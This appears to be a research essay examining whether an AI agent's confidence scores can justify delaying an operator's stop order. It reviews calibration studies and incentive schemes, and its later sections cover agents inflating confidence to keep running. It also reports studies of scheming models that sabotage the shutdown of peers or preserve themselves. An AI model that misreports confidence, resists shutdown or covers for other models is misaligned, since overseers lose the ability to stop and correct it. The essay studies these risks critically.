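A gate relies on an agent's confidence being accurate before the task is finished. *Last Step Matters*, by Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that tested JEV, measured this accuracy directly. They ran five open models, ranging from 27 billion to a trillion parameters, on three sets of hard research questions, two of which require long web searches. The agent gave a confidence from 0 to 100 at every step. At the halfway point, average confidence was 77%, but about 31% of the runs went on to succeed.

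They then checked how many failing runs they would catch by treating low confidence as a sign of failure. At the halfway point, a cut-off of 0.8 caught 62% of them and a cut-off of 0.9 caught 96%. A gate delays the stop when confidence is high, so it would delay the stop in the other 38% of failing runs with t at 0.8, and in 4% with t at 0.9.

With t at 0.9, the gate would delay only about 12% of the stops in successful runs, compared with 4% in failing ones. With t at 0.8, it would delay about 52% of the stops in successful runs. The 12% and 52% are rough estimates, because they are based on averages that Li and colleagues report over fifteen combinations of model and question set. A score of 0.9 or more is therefore about three times as common in successful runs as in failing ones. In the 10,000-run example, a run with a score that high and a stop order would be about 65% likely to be good.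 If delaying a justified stop does ten times as much harm as obeying a mistaken one, a delay is justified only when the run is at least 91% likely to be good.

Confidence became much more informative only once the run was complete, which is too late to help anyone decide whether to stop it. Its AUROC was 0.60 at the halfway point, below 0.70 with nine tenths of the run complete, and 0.85 at completion. Even then, about a quarter of the failing runs had a confidence of 0.9 or more.

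According to Li and colleagues, a research agent's early confidence is a poor guide to its result because the agent keeps changing where it looks. In 87% of runs on one of the web-search sets, the agent abandoned its line of search at least once, and the average was 8.5 times per run. An agent may be confident at step ten in a line of search that it has dropped by step fifteen. After the last change, confidence began to track the result.

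If that explanation is right, confidence should be more informative where early actions have lasting effects. It was more informative on TerminalBench, where agents work at a command line and their commands create and alter files. The AUROC at the halfway point was between 0.66 and 0.78 for the three models tested, and agents changed direction much less often. A database migration is much more like this than like a web search, so these are the most encouraging mid-run figures for anyone who wants a gate. Unfortunately, lasting effects also make a delayed stop more harmful, because stopping the agent does not restore the records it has already deleted.

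### Hard tasks and failing runs

A predictor of agent failure can have a high AUROC without helping anyone decide whether to stop a particular run. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, show this with two programming tasks that the same agent attempted ten times each. It solved one nine times and the other once. A predictor could ignore what happens in each run and give every attempt at the easy task a 10% chance of failure and every attempt at the hard task a 90% chance. Its AUROC would be 0.90 over all twenty runs but 0.50 within either task, because all ten attempts at a task get the same score.

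A benchmark contains hundreds or thousands of tasks, so almost every pair of a success and a failure comes from two different tasks. This was true of more than 99.9% of the pairs in two of the collections that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied. They therefore compared a success with a failure only when both came from the same model attempting the same task.

In about 80,000 coding runs by three Llama models, a predictor trained on the agent's visible behaviour had an AUROC of 0.69 after five turns. Comparing only attempts at the same task, the AUROC was 0.54, rising to 0.60 after ten turns and 0.65 after twenty, although fewer than half of the runs lasted that long. In about 67,000 runs by another model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, the within-task AUROC stayed between 0.49 and 0.50, about chance, over the first twenty turns. For this model, the predictor had learned something about which tasks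 were hard but nothing detectable about which attempts were failing.

Task difficulty can be useful to a gate. If an agent nearly always fails at some kind of migration, an order to stop one is probably right. But the designer can learn this from past runs before the agent starts, and could then turn the gate off for that kind of work without using a live score. The reason to check the agent's confidence when the order arrives is to learn about the current run, and these predictors were bad at judging that.

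The same effect may partly explain the TerminalBench figures. They come from comparing runs across 89 different tasks, so an AUROC of 0.78 could partly reflect the agent's ability to recognize a hard task. This also applies to Kaddour and colleagues' figures, and it makes their AUROC of 0.51 or 0.52 look even worse, because differences in difficulty alone should have raised it.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also replayed recorded runs to find out when abandoning a run early helps. With a fixed amount of computing, early stopping increased the number of solved tasks only if the within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 to 0.93. That range applies to saving computing, where a wrongly abandoned run only has to be restarted, and a gate on stop orders would need its own calculation from L and V. Still, the early monitors they tested scored between 0.50 and 0.55.

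### Training the forecast

Agents may be bad at forecasting their own runs because nobody has trained them to do it. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) tried training Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to make these forecasts in text-based environments where an agent does household chores, explores a game or shops online.

In the live version of the training, the agent attempts each task six times and states its confidence at every step. When an attempt ends, each step's confidence c earns

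1 − (c − Y)²,

where Y is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. This is the Brier score turned into a reward, so honest forecasts pay best. Training also rewards success at the task. The success rate in the household chores stayed at about 20%, while in the text game it rose from 15% to 26%.

On the household chores, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the exact reward. As Hathidara notes, much of that drop came from the agent learning to report low confidence. Only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful attempts, partly because failed attempts were longer, and the agent's average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%.

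The AUROC over the first three steps also rose, from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, so the training produced an early forecast, which few other methods do. But Hathidara detected no improvement when comparing attempts at the same task. The agent had learned to recognise from the first step which tasks it was going to fail, but not which attempts at a given task would fail. In the text game, training did improve the comparison between attempts at the same task, by 0.27 at the first step (interval 0.11 to 0.43). The gain was 0.07 over the first three steps, and there was none over the whole run.

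A gate would depend on the highest confidence scores. In the household chores, between 56% and 66% of the most confident tenth of early steps came from attempts that succeeded, compared with 49% before training; overall, 20% of attempts succeeded. Training helped, but more than a third of the most confident steps still came from failed attempts. Raising t would not reliably reduce that share, because within the top tenth, higher confidence didn't reliably go with more success.

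Hathidara also trained the model on recorded runs from all three environments, one run per task, and the gains there look larger. In the shopping environment, for example, AUROC rose from 0.46 to 0.85. As a check, the paper tested a predictor given only the number of steps taken and the length of the agent's output, not its confidence. This predictor reached 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80 in the three environments, beating the trained confidence in two of them. Long runs tend to fail, so a high AUROC can reflect the length of a run rather than insight into the task.

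### Reading the whole run

Zhang and colleagues leave the agent as it is and calculate a score from its token probabilities over the entire run. They reduce these to 48 numbers, such as how confidence changes from step to step, how much it varies within a step, how confident the agent was at the first and last steps, and the number of steps. A simple weighted formula, fitted to past runs with known results, turns the 48 numbers into a probability.

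They tested this on eight benchmarks, from factual questions to GAIA, a set of open-ended problems that require planning and tools. The version that keeps only the most useful of the 48 numbers had an AUROC of 0.75 on simple factual questions, 0.71 on graduate-level science questions and 0.64 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions. On GAIA, the AUROC was 0.69 when they fitted the formula to GAIA and 0.65 when they fitted it to the other seven benchmarks.

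On Humanity's Last Exam, the ECE of the agent's stated confidence was 0.66. The formula reduced it to 0.03, close to perfect calibration, but raised the AUROC only from 0.61 to 0.64. As with temperature scaling, it was much easier to match average confidence to the overall success rate than to distinguish successful runs from failed ones.

A gate would have to apply this method before the task is finished. The most useful number usually described the first or last step, and on the science questions the last step mattered most. If an operator interrupts a migration halfway through, there is no last step to put into the formula. Zhang and colleagues suggest applying the same approach to unfinished runs, but the results above are for finished ones.

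### Reading the activations

Probes might do better, since in Huang and colleagues' tests on factual questions they picked up information that the output probabilities had lost. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) tried two kinds of probe on agents. One averages the activations from the end of each action over the run and predicts success from the average. The other measures how the activations change from step to step, for instance whether they move steadily in one direction or wander.

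The experiments used three small open coding models, of 6.7 to 14 billion parameters, on tasks of at most ten turns involving a command line, a database or Python. The probe on averaged activations had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84. Token probabilities alone scored between 0.45 and 0.70, and Zhang and colleagues' 48 numbers scored between 0.58 and 0.80. One of the two probes was best in all nine combinations of model and task type.

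Mammen and colleagues calculate that their probe would take less than a twentieth of a millisecond to run on a live agent, which is fast enough to use during a task. But the predictions they tested again came only after the agent had done its work, because they averaged the activations over all its actions except the final "submit". They didn't test what the probe could predict after two or three actions. Each model also made only one attempt per task, so the results can't show how much of the 0.84 comes from recognising easy database questions.

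The best evidence that a model's activations can be used to predict failure early comes from *Doomed from the Start* (2026), which trained probes to identify hopeless runs so they could be abandoned. In TextCraft, a text-based crafting game, the probes for two small Qwen models scored 0.86 and 0.81 after a single round. In the online shopping environment, the probe for the smaller Qwen model rose from 0.59 to 0.90 by the third round, while the probe for a small Llama model started near chance.

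After one round the agent has hardly done anything, so a score of 0.86 probably reflects the task more than the attempt. The jump from 0.59 to 0.90 is harder to attribute to the task, which was the same in rounds one and three. Some of the jump could come from runs that ended early and dropped out of the comparison, but it may well be a real early sign of failure.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues looked for the same thing on harder tasks. They used open models that had attempted 500 software tasks ten times each, recorded the activations after one, three, five and ten turns, and compared attempts at the same task. The early signal was weak. For one model, the test had an 80% chance of detecting a within-task AUROC as low as 0.55, so it would have detected a strong signal of the kind they were looking for. Their probes were deliberately simple, and a more complex one might find more.

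These results can both be right. The models in *Doomed from the Start* have between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters and fail at short, simple tasks, perhaps by making obvious mistakes in the second round. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that signs of failure within a task were stronger for weaker agents. If that holds generally, the signal a gate needs would be faintest in the agents people are most likely to trust with a live database.

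### Success is the only thing anyone scored

All of these studies score a run on whether the agent succeeded at its task, such as whether a software patch passed the tests or a research agent found the right answer. None of them measures whether continuing did any damage or whether anyone still wanted the work done.

The agents could usually do little damage. The research agents only searched and read web pages. For the database tasks, Mammen and colleagues told the agents not to run any statement that changed data, which rules out the kind of action that worried the operator in the migration example. A wrong patch in a test copy of software harms nobody, and stopping the agent thirty seconds sooner would have saved a little computing.

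Task success doesn't show whether an agent harmed a live database. An agent that copies nothing and leaves the old tables untouched has failed and scores 0, as does one that wipes them. A completed migration scores 1 even if it deletes the tables the lawyer asked for. To test whether a confidence score can separate runs that were safe to continue from those that weren't, researchers would have to record what was in the database when the stop command arrived and what was left thirty seconds later.

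## Why confidence that was accurate in testing fails under new conditions

A system's confidence scores can pass every test and still be wrong when somebody orders a stop. Calibration describes how a system performs on a particular set of cases, so it can change when the cases change.

Suppose the migration agent reports 97% confidence on every run. In testing, 90% of the runs moved simple tables, which it gets right 99% of the time. The other 10% moved linked tables, whose records refer to records elsewhere, and it gets those right 79% of the time. Then the company reaches a part of the database where 70% of the tables are linked.

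In testing: 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 79% = 97%

Now: 0.3 × 99% + 0.7 × 79% = 85%

The agent still handles each kind of table as well as before and still reports 97% confidence, but 15% of its runs now fail, up from 3%.

The score becomes miscalibrated because the agent reports the same number for both kinds of table. If it had reported 99% for simple tables and 79% for linked ones, it would have stayed calibrated on any mix of the two. A change in the mix therefore causes miscalibration only when the agent gives the same score to cases with different chances of success. System A from the twenty invented runs is the extreme case. It reported 70% every time, so it is calibrated only while the overall success rate stays at 70%.

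Ovadia and others demonstrated the problem early, in image and text classifiers, in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019). Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, cite that work for the finding that repairs made after training, such as temperature scaling, perform poorly under distribution shift. (They are a different group from Xie, Liu and Yao, who retrained Qwen3-4B.)

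### Inputs, failure rates, difficulty and updates

The linked tables are a change in the inputs. This kind of change is the easiest to correct for, because anyone who knows the new mix of tables and the success rate for each kind can recalculate the overall success rate.

Failure can also become more common. Suppose 80% of migrations succeeded in testing, but the company now moves older, damaged databases, and only 50% succeed. If the same shares of successful and failed runs still score 0.97, Elkan's formula gives the new chance of success for a run with that score. The overall odds of success have fallen by a factor of four, from 4:1 to 1:1, so the odds for a run that scores 0.97 also fall by a factor of four, from about 32:1 to about 8:1. That run now has about an 89% chance of success instead of 97%.

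That correction fails if the work gets harder in a way that also misleads the agent. For example, some damaged records may look intact, so the agent gives high scores to bad runs that it would previously have scored low. The designer then needs results from the new conditions to learn how often bad runs get high scores there.

An update may change the system itself. Xie, Tang and colleagues found that expected calibration error (ECE) was lowest early in training and then rose, while accuracy improved only slightly. An update that makes an agent a little more accurate could therefore make its confidence less reliable.

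Not every model update makes confidence estimates less accurate. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, trained a probe on the activations of one version of a language model, then applied it to earlier and later versions. AUROC stayed between 0.87 and 0.89, and ECE between 0.09 and 0.12. The results were less consistent on later versions of a model that was trained by another method and had learned to write out its reasoning about its own confidence. The researchers suspect that this changed the activations too much for the probe to read properly.

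### What a conformal guarantee needs

Conformal prediction seems to avoid these problems. It uses past cases to set a limit on future errors, and it doesn't require the model's scores to be calibrated.

To apply it to a gate, an engineer could collect 99 past runs that failed, rank them by the agent's confidence, and set t just above the fifth-highest score. If the next failing run is the same kind of run as the others, it is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It has a 5% chance of ranking in the top five, so the gate would delay the stop in at most 5% of failing runs.

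The argument depends on exchangeability, which means that shuffling the 100 runs, including the new one, would not change the probabilities. Suppose the 99 old runs failed because of copying errors, which the agent often noticed, lowering its confidence, but the new run is failing because the agent has mistaken the live database for a test copy. The agent has noticed nothing wrong, so its confidence score may well be among the highest, and the 5% limit doesn't apply.

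Runs that people order to stop are unlikely to be exchangeable with past runs, because someone has picked them out for looking wrong. They probably also cluster around software updates, outages and new kinds of data, when operators watch more closely and past runs are a poorer guide. An engineer could set the limit using only runs that people had stopped, but there are fewer of those, and nobody knows how most of them would have ended.

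In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) prove a guarantee for their method that requires new cases to come from the same source as the old ones, and they note that the guarantee no longer holds under distribution shift. The guarantee is also about whether the model would give the same answer again, not whether the answer is right.

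### A predictor moved to a different agent

*Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) tested a predictor with the same 95% threshold as the gate in the database example. The predictor is a separate program that reads an agent's actions and the responses to them. It ends a run early once it is at least 95% confident that the run will succeed, or that it will fail. Cao used 4,989 recorded runs in which ten models attempted the same 500 software tasks. He trained the predictor on runs from nine of the models and tested it on runs from the tenth, repeating this for each model.

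Across all ten models, the predictor's confidence was nearly accurate when it predicted success, averaging 96.6% for runs that succeeded 94.6% of the time. But in the 235 GPT-5 mini runs where it predicted success, its confidence averaged 97% and only 78% succeeded.

Part of the gap arose because GPT-5 mini's overall success rate differed from that of the other nine models. Cao corrected for this by adjusting the odds using GPT-5 mini's actual success rate, which nobody would know before trying the model. The correction lowered the average confidence to about 93%, still 14 points too high. In a follow-up test with the same correction, raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.975 widened the gap from 11 points to 17.

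Cao found no general failure across agents. The other large errors were in predictions of failure, including gaps of about 11 points for two Claude models. On a second benchmark, TerminalBench, the predictor never became 95% confident that a GPT-5 mini run would succeed, so the main result could not be checked there. The average over ten models looked safe even though the error for one model was large, and only that model's own results revealed the problem.

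### Medical questions

A confidence score that is informative on routine questions can become almost uninformative on specialist ones. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (She, Deng and colleagues, 2026) examines software that looks up medical documents only when a model's confidence is low. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, 500 multiple-choice questions from each of three sets. They measured confidence as the gap between the probabilities of the model's two most likely options.

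| Questions | Correct without documents | Correct with documents | AUROC of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing exam | 72.2% | 74.6% | 0.78 |
| Health and biology | 80.8% | 79.4% | 0.89 |
| Specialist medicine | 14.8% | 26.0% | 0.51 |

An engineer who tested the software on the licensing exam would have had good reason to trust its confidence score. But on the specialist questions, where the documents helped most, the score was almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. The best policy for those questions was to look up documents every time.

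The researchers tried five ways of correcting the score, and the best raised AUROC from 0.506 to 0.507. One correction gave more weight to confidence on questions resembling the licensing exam, an idea they took from a version of conformal prediction designed for distribution shift. It failed because all the specialist questions looked about equally unfamiliar.

Some of the paper's claims go further than its data. It says higher confidence went with wrong answers on the specialist questions, based on AUROC figures of about 0.39 in a sample of 200. Only about 30 of those answers were right, so chance alone could move the figure by roughly 0.11 in either direction. The paper's tables also give different values for the same signal, but all of them can safely be read as near chance.

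Size and accuracy didn't reliably prevent the problem. She, Deng and colleagues also asked five much larger models to state their confidence. For three of them, AUROC was sharply lower on the specialist questions than on the licensing exam. It fell from 0.87 to 0.61 for Qwen3.7-Plus, for example, and from 0.84 to 0.54 for GLM-5.1. The other two, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6, had an AUROC near chance even on the licensing exam, although they answered more than 90% of it correctly.

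### Methods that keep much of their calibration

Several methods from 2026 do better when the questions change. Ni and colleagues compared three ways of teaching Qwen3-8B to judge its answers while it trained on about 40,000 maths problems. In two of them, RLCR and DCPO, the model states its confidence and training rewards accurate confidence. The third is their own probe, CoCal. They then tested all three on factual questions.

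In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) also trained models on maths problems. Their models output one confidence estimate before reasoning and another after answering. Training compares the first estimate with the model's success rate over several attempts at the problem, and the second with whether that particular answer was right.

Xie, Tang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on easy school science questions. Their method keeps a copy of the model from early in training and penalises the finished model if its predictions move too far from the copy's. Zollo and colleagues' method learns from whether a model gives the same answer twice, but needs only one answer when in use.

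The table gives the ECE of each method on questions like those it learned from, and then on other questions.

| Method | Familiar questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| RLCR, tested by Ni and colleagues | Maths 0.105 | Factual 0.354 |
| DCPO, tested by Ni and colleagues | Maths 0.139 | Factual 0.483 |
| CoCal, tested by Ni and colleagues | Maths 0.103 | Factual 0.104 |
| CALIBER, 7 billion parameters | Maths 0.028 | Graduate science 0.093, trivia 0.082, obscure facts 0.296 |
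| CALIBER, 30 billion parameters | Maths 0.022 | Graduate science 0.025, trivia 0.111, obscure facts 0.399 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, tested by Xie, Tang and colleagues | Easy science 0.065 | Harder science 0.183, common sense 0.254 |
| Early-copy method of Xie, Tang and colleagues | Easy science 0.017 | Harder science 0.093, common sense 0.125 |
| Repeated-answer method of Zollo and colleagues | Maths 0.046, factual 0.119 | Other maths 0.095, other factual 0.157 |

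CoCal's ECE hardly changed, even though the model's accuracy fell from 64% on maths to 31% on the factual questions. The larger CALIBER model did almost as well on graduate science as on maths, and its AUROC rose from 0.80 on maths to 0.86 on trivia. So a change of subject doesn't have to ruin a confidence score, and how developers train the score makes a large difference.

A model can have a low ECE even when its confidence has become worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, which AUROC measures. AUROC fell from 0.90 on maths to 0.73 on factual questions for the version of CoCal trained on right-or-wrong labels. The smaller CALIBER model had an AUROC of only 0.59 on graduate science.

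Some repairs did worse under new conditions than no repair. Zollo and colleagues tested a simpler version of their method that only rescales token probabilities. Its calibration error (ECE) was 0.045 on maths questions like those used to fit it. When they fitted it on one set of maths problems and tested it on another, its ECE was 0.140, worse than the 0.101 for the unrepaired probabilities.

All these tests replace one set of written questions with another. The hardest change was to questions about obscure facts, of which the CALIBER models knew only about 5%. Zollo and colleagues also tested their method across languages, where its ECE was 0.076. In every test the model answers each question separately, so a mistake on one doesn't alter the next.

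The new questions were also less of a departure from the models' general training than from their confidence training. The vast amount of text used to train a language model probably covers most trivia topics, even if its confidence training covered only maths, so the model may have enough information to detect when an answer is shaky. The agent that mistakes a live database for a test copy has no such hint, because everything it has processed so far is consistent with that mistake.

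The test used ordinary questions, not ones chosen because something seemed to be going wrong. An expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.10, averaged over hundreds of these questions, puts no useful limit on the error in the few cases that alarm an operator.

### Knowing that conditions have changed

A system could allow for new conditions if it knew that it was in them. Suppose the agent's 97% is accurate when conditions match those in testing, but its true chance of success is 60% when they don't. If w is the probability that conditions match, its overall chance is

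w × 97% + (1 − w) × 60%.

For this to reach 95%, w must be at least 94.6%. So no one can rely on the 97% unless the agent is about 95% sure that nothing important has changed, and that estimate is also reliable.

Checking an agent's confidence score with a second score, for whether conditions still match those in testing, is circular. The agent's ability to notice change was tested on a limited set of changes, and the current change may be of another kind. A third score could estimate whether the second is still accurate, but it would need the same check. An agent that has mistaken the live database for a test copy would get both of the first two scores wrong. It would be unusually certain that conditions match those in testing because it believes it is in a test.

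Operators can also fail to notice that conditions have changed, but they don't rely only on the agent's picture of the situation.

Evidence from outside a system can show whether its confidence is still accurate. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) used a language model as a cheap judge of other models' answers. They calibrated its scores against a small number of trusted labels from GPT-5, then collected a few more trusted labels for each new system to check whether the calibration still held.

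In a test with 4,961 prompts, the calibration carried over from one system to three others but failed on another that was deliberately unhelpful. That system's calibrated scores were 0.31 too high on average. The fresh labels revealed the error, and the method reported no score for that system unless someone recalibrated the judge.

That check works because the labels come from the new conditions and from a source other than the judge. During a thirty-second delay, only the operator can supply a new judgment, and she has just done so by ordering a stop. The gate delays her order because of the same score that the order calls into question.

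### A separate, simple detector

A designer could reply that a small separate program can detect a change in conditions, which is much easier than judging whether a migration is going well. The program would only have to compare present conditions with those in testing and turn the gate off if they differ. A false alarm would do little harm, because the operator's stop would then take effect at once.

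This is a good answer for some changes. A program can turn the gate off whenever the agent's version number differs from the one the engineers tested. It can also restrict the gate to a list of approved servers. That would catch the agent that mistakes the live database for a test copy, provided the program reads the server's address directly rather than relying on the agent to report it.

Detecting changes that nobody listed in advance requires a statistical detector, which can miss many of them. Xie, Tang and colleagues tested whether image classifiers could distinguish images like those they had trained on from unfamiliar ones. When the cut-off was set to accept 95% of the familiar images, the classifiers also accepted 56% to 81% of the unfamiliar ones, depending on the images and on how the classifier had been trained. The test used the classifiers themselves as detectors, so a purpose-built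 detector might do better.

A gate with a detector as good as the best of these would still delay 95 of every 100 high-confidence stop orders under familiar conditions and 56 of every 100 under changed ones. If equal numbers of these orders came under each, more than a third of the delayed orders would come from conditions in which nobody had tested the score.

She, Deng and colleagues built a separate detector, a simple classifier that distinguished licensing-exam questions from specialist ones. It recognised the shift but couldn't identify which specialist answers were wrong. That would be enough for a gate, because the designer could turn the gate off for all specialist questions. But the classifier learned from examples of both kinds of question, and a designer has no examples of an unforeseen emergency.

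Some changes also don't affect any of the data the detector can read. The lawyer's phone call changes neither the database nor the agent, so the program would find no difference and leave the gate on.

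## Systems that gain by reporting high confidence

A confidence score can be too high by accident, as when an agent mistakes the live database for a test copy. A rule that delays a stop command when confidence is high adds another cause, because a high score then keeps the system running. If runs that continue earn more reward in training than runs that stop, training will make high scores more common, even if the system doesn't plan or want anything.

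### When the forecast decides whether the run continues

The Brier score normally makes honesty pay. Suppose a system believes that its migration has a 30% chance of success, and its developer charges it the squared gap between its report and the result. Its average loss is

0.3 × (1 − 0.3)² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21 if it reports 0.3, and

0.3 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.7 × 0.9² = 0.57 if it reports 0.9.

Overstating therefore costs it 0.36, which is the square of the distance between 0.9 and 0.3.

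Now suppose an operator orders a stop, and a gate refuses the order if the system reports confidence of 0.9 or more. If the gate refuses, the run continues to the end, and the developer scores the report against the outcome. If the system reports 0.3, the run stops and nobody learns how it would have ended, so the developer can't score the report. The best report then depends on how much reward the system gets for a stopped run.

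| How the developer pays | Average pay for reporting 0.3 | Average pay for reporting 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minus the loss, if every run could be scored | 0.79 | 0.43 |
| 1 minus the loss, and nothing for a stopped run | 0 | 0.43 |
| Minus the loss, and nothing for a stopped run | 0 | −0.57 |

In the middle row, the system earns 0.43 by overstating its confidence and nothing by being honest. In the bottom row, where the developer only gives penalties, the system does better by understating it. A system that is 95% sure loses 0.0475 on average if it reports 0.95, but it loses nothing if it reports 0.5 and gets stopped. Understating is safer for the operator, but the gate would then hardly ever delay a mistaken stop.

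Requiring the system to report before it knows whether anyone will order a stop helps a little, because the developer can then score the report in all the ordinary runs. Suppose operators stop 2.6% of runs, as in the 10,000-run example, and the system can't tell which ones. With the payments in the middle row, a system that is 30% sure now does better by reporting honestly. But one that is between about 76% and 90% sure still gains by reporting 0.9, because the expected penalty for such a small exaggeration is very small.

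A developer could also give a flat reward of 0.91 for every stopped run, which is the average reward for continuing when a system is exactly 90% sure. A system then does better by continuing only if it is more than 90% sure. This solves the problem as long as the system gains nothing else from continuing. If finishing adds another 0.1, perhaps from a separate reward for completed tasks, the system gains by overstating its confidence whenever it is more than 77.5% sure. The flat reward also gives a struggling system a reason to provoke a stop order, since a run with a 50% chance of success receives an average of only 0.75 if nobody stops it.

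Hathidara's training improved some agents' early forecasts. It avoided this problem because every attempt ran until it ended and every report got a score. Adding a gate to that training would have changed what the agents learned to report.

### What it takes to make honesty pay

Researchers have studied the same problem with human experts who care about the decision that follows their forecast. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, imagines a mayor who plans a ceremony in the park but will rent a banquet hall if the chance of rain is high enough. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gets a small kickback if the mayor rents it.

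Suppose the mayor will rent the hall if the forecast is at least 40%, and the forecaster believes the chance is 30%. The kickback is worth 0.05 to him, on a scale where a perfect forecast earns 1. Saying 40% lowers his expected Brier score by 0.01 but gets him the kickback, so he says 40%. Boutilier proves that the mayor can make an honest forecast the forecaster's best choice only by paying him a proper score minus whatever he gains from her decision. Here she would deduct 0.05 whenever she rents the hall.

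To do that, the mayor has to know how much the kickback is worth. If it is worth 0.05 and she deducts only 0.04, the remaining 0.01 can move his forecast by up to ten points. Boutilier also works out limits on the damage. His temptation to misreport is greatest near the threshold, where the mayor is almost indifferent between the park and the hall, so a small error about the kickback does her little harm.

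The designer of a gate would have to know how much the system values continuing, on the same scale as the score. She knows the training rewards, but a trained model's preferences may not match them, and a scheming system would hide its preferences. Keeping the threshold secret would only partly help, since Boutilier points out that an expert who has to guess the decision rule has less reason to misreport but still has some.

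Unlike the designer, the mayor can always score the forecast, because it rains or stays dry wherever she holds the ceremony. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) studies decisions where the decision-maker learns the result of only the chosen option. In its example, a company will invest in either solar or wind energy, whichever seems more likely to make a profit. The current forecast gives solar a two-thirds chance and wind two fifths. An expert agrees about wind but believes that solar has only a one-third chance. The company pays experts for improving the forecast of the option it chooses.

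If the expert is honest, the company chooses wind, and he earns zero because he has not improved the wind forecast. If he claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, and he expects to earn 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast. He gains by steering the company to the worse option even though he has no stake in either kind of energy.

Chen and colleagues prove that a decision maker can give strict incentives for honesty about every option only if she chooses at random, with some chance of taking each one. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, explain that she then divides each payment by the probability of the option she took, so that unlikely options pay more.

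Applying this to a gate would mean sometimes refusing a stop order even when the system reports low confidence. Suppose the software refuses 1% of stop orders when the reported confidence is below 0.9 and 99% when it is 0.9 or higher. If the system that is 30% sure reports honestly, it earns 100 × 0.79 in one run out of a hundred, an average of 0.79. If it reports 0.9, it averages 0.43, so honesty is again better by 0.36. But in the 10,000-run example, about one bad run would continue to the end to keep the reports honest, despite the operator's stop order and the system's low confidence. Few operators would accept that on a live database. A developer could do it on test copies, where refusing a stop does no harm, provided the system behaves the same way on the live one.

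Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, avoid the random choice by paying experts for how well they predict the decision maker's own evidence about the options, rather than the final result. For the migration, an engineer could inspect a sample of the copied records and score the agent's report against what he finds, whether or not the run continues. The method works only if the decision maker's evidence is independent of the experts' evidence and the experts don't collude. A second agent built on the same model would be a poor inspector, because it may make the same mistakes.

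The last method is to ask for a recommendation and pay according to the results. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, show why paying for accuracy doesn't work. If an adviser is paid a Brier score for his forecast of the plan he recommends, he earns a perfect 1 for a plan that is certain to fail and 0.75 for one with even odds, so he recommends the plan that will fail. Giving him a share of the gains or losses solves this. Suppose a system receives 1% of whatever the company gains or loses, and continuing has a 30% chance of gaining £10,000 and a 70% chance of losing £5,000. Continuing would lose the company an average of £500, and the system £5, so the system does best to recommend stopping.

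A system with such a share and no other interests is much like the robot in the off-switch game. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that the decision maker can then get an honest recommendation and an honest estimate of its value, but can't also reward honesty about anything else, such as the chance of a particular outcome. She also has to measure the gains and losses properly, because if she leaves out the evidence in the old tables, the system will recommend destroying it.

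### The argument from scheming

All of these payments work only if they outweigh the system's other interests, and a scheming system may have interests that no payment from the developer can match. If such a system prefers to keep running, knows that a high report delays a stop, and can report any number it likes, it would report high confidence every time, however likely it was to be right. Its reported confidence would then be useless for deciding whether to delay a stop.

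A scheming system and a confident honest one would both report high confidence, so the report can't show which kind of system produced it. A high report may even be slight evidence of scheming. In the 10,000-run example, confidence was high in 152 of the 258 runs that operators tried to stop, or 59%. If those runs came from honest systems and a scheming system always reports high confidence, a high report is 1.7 times as common from the scheming system. A designer who had thought there was a 1% chance of scheming should raise that estimate to about 1.7%, but the gate treats the high report as a reason to let the system continue.

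A report of low confidence would be informative, because on these assumptions only an honest system makes one. But a gate doesn't act on low reports, so the stop the operator had already ordered would go ahead anyway.

### What the shutdown tests show

The argument is valid, so its strength depends on whether real systems meet the three conditions. Most of the evidence is about whether systems act to keep running. In September 2026, Amelie Knecht and three co-authors published a study of 17 models in which one agent could interfere with the shutdown of another. Financial Express reports that they found sabotage in 38.3% of the runs with several agents, compared with 8.4% in control experiments. Sabotage was more common when the shutdown was harder to reverse and when more agents took part. Telling the agents not to interfere reduced sabotage but did not eliminate it.

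How often a model acts to preserve itself can depend heavily on the setting. *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* tested four models, all superseded by late 2026, on shutdown decisions. When nothing in the test mentioned another model, GPT-4o acted to preserve itself in 1% of cases and Gemini 3 Flash in 2%. When the test did mention one, the figures rose to 43% and 83%. The researchers also describe different patterns of behavior among the models, including full compliance.

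A second agent's estimate of the first agent's confidence may be unreliable if agents protect one another. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) covers research from UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz in which leading models used deception and sabotage to stop other models from being turned off. A supervising agent that behaved this way could inflate its confidence estimate for the agent it was supposed to check.

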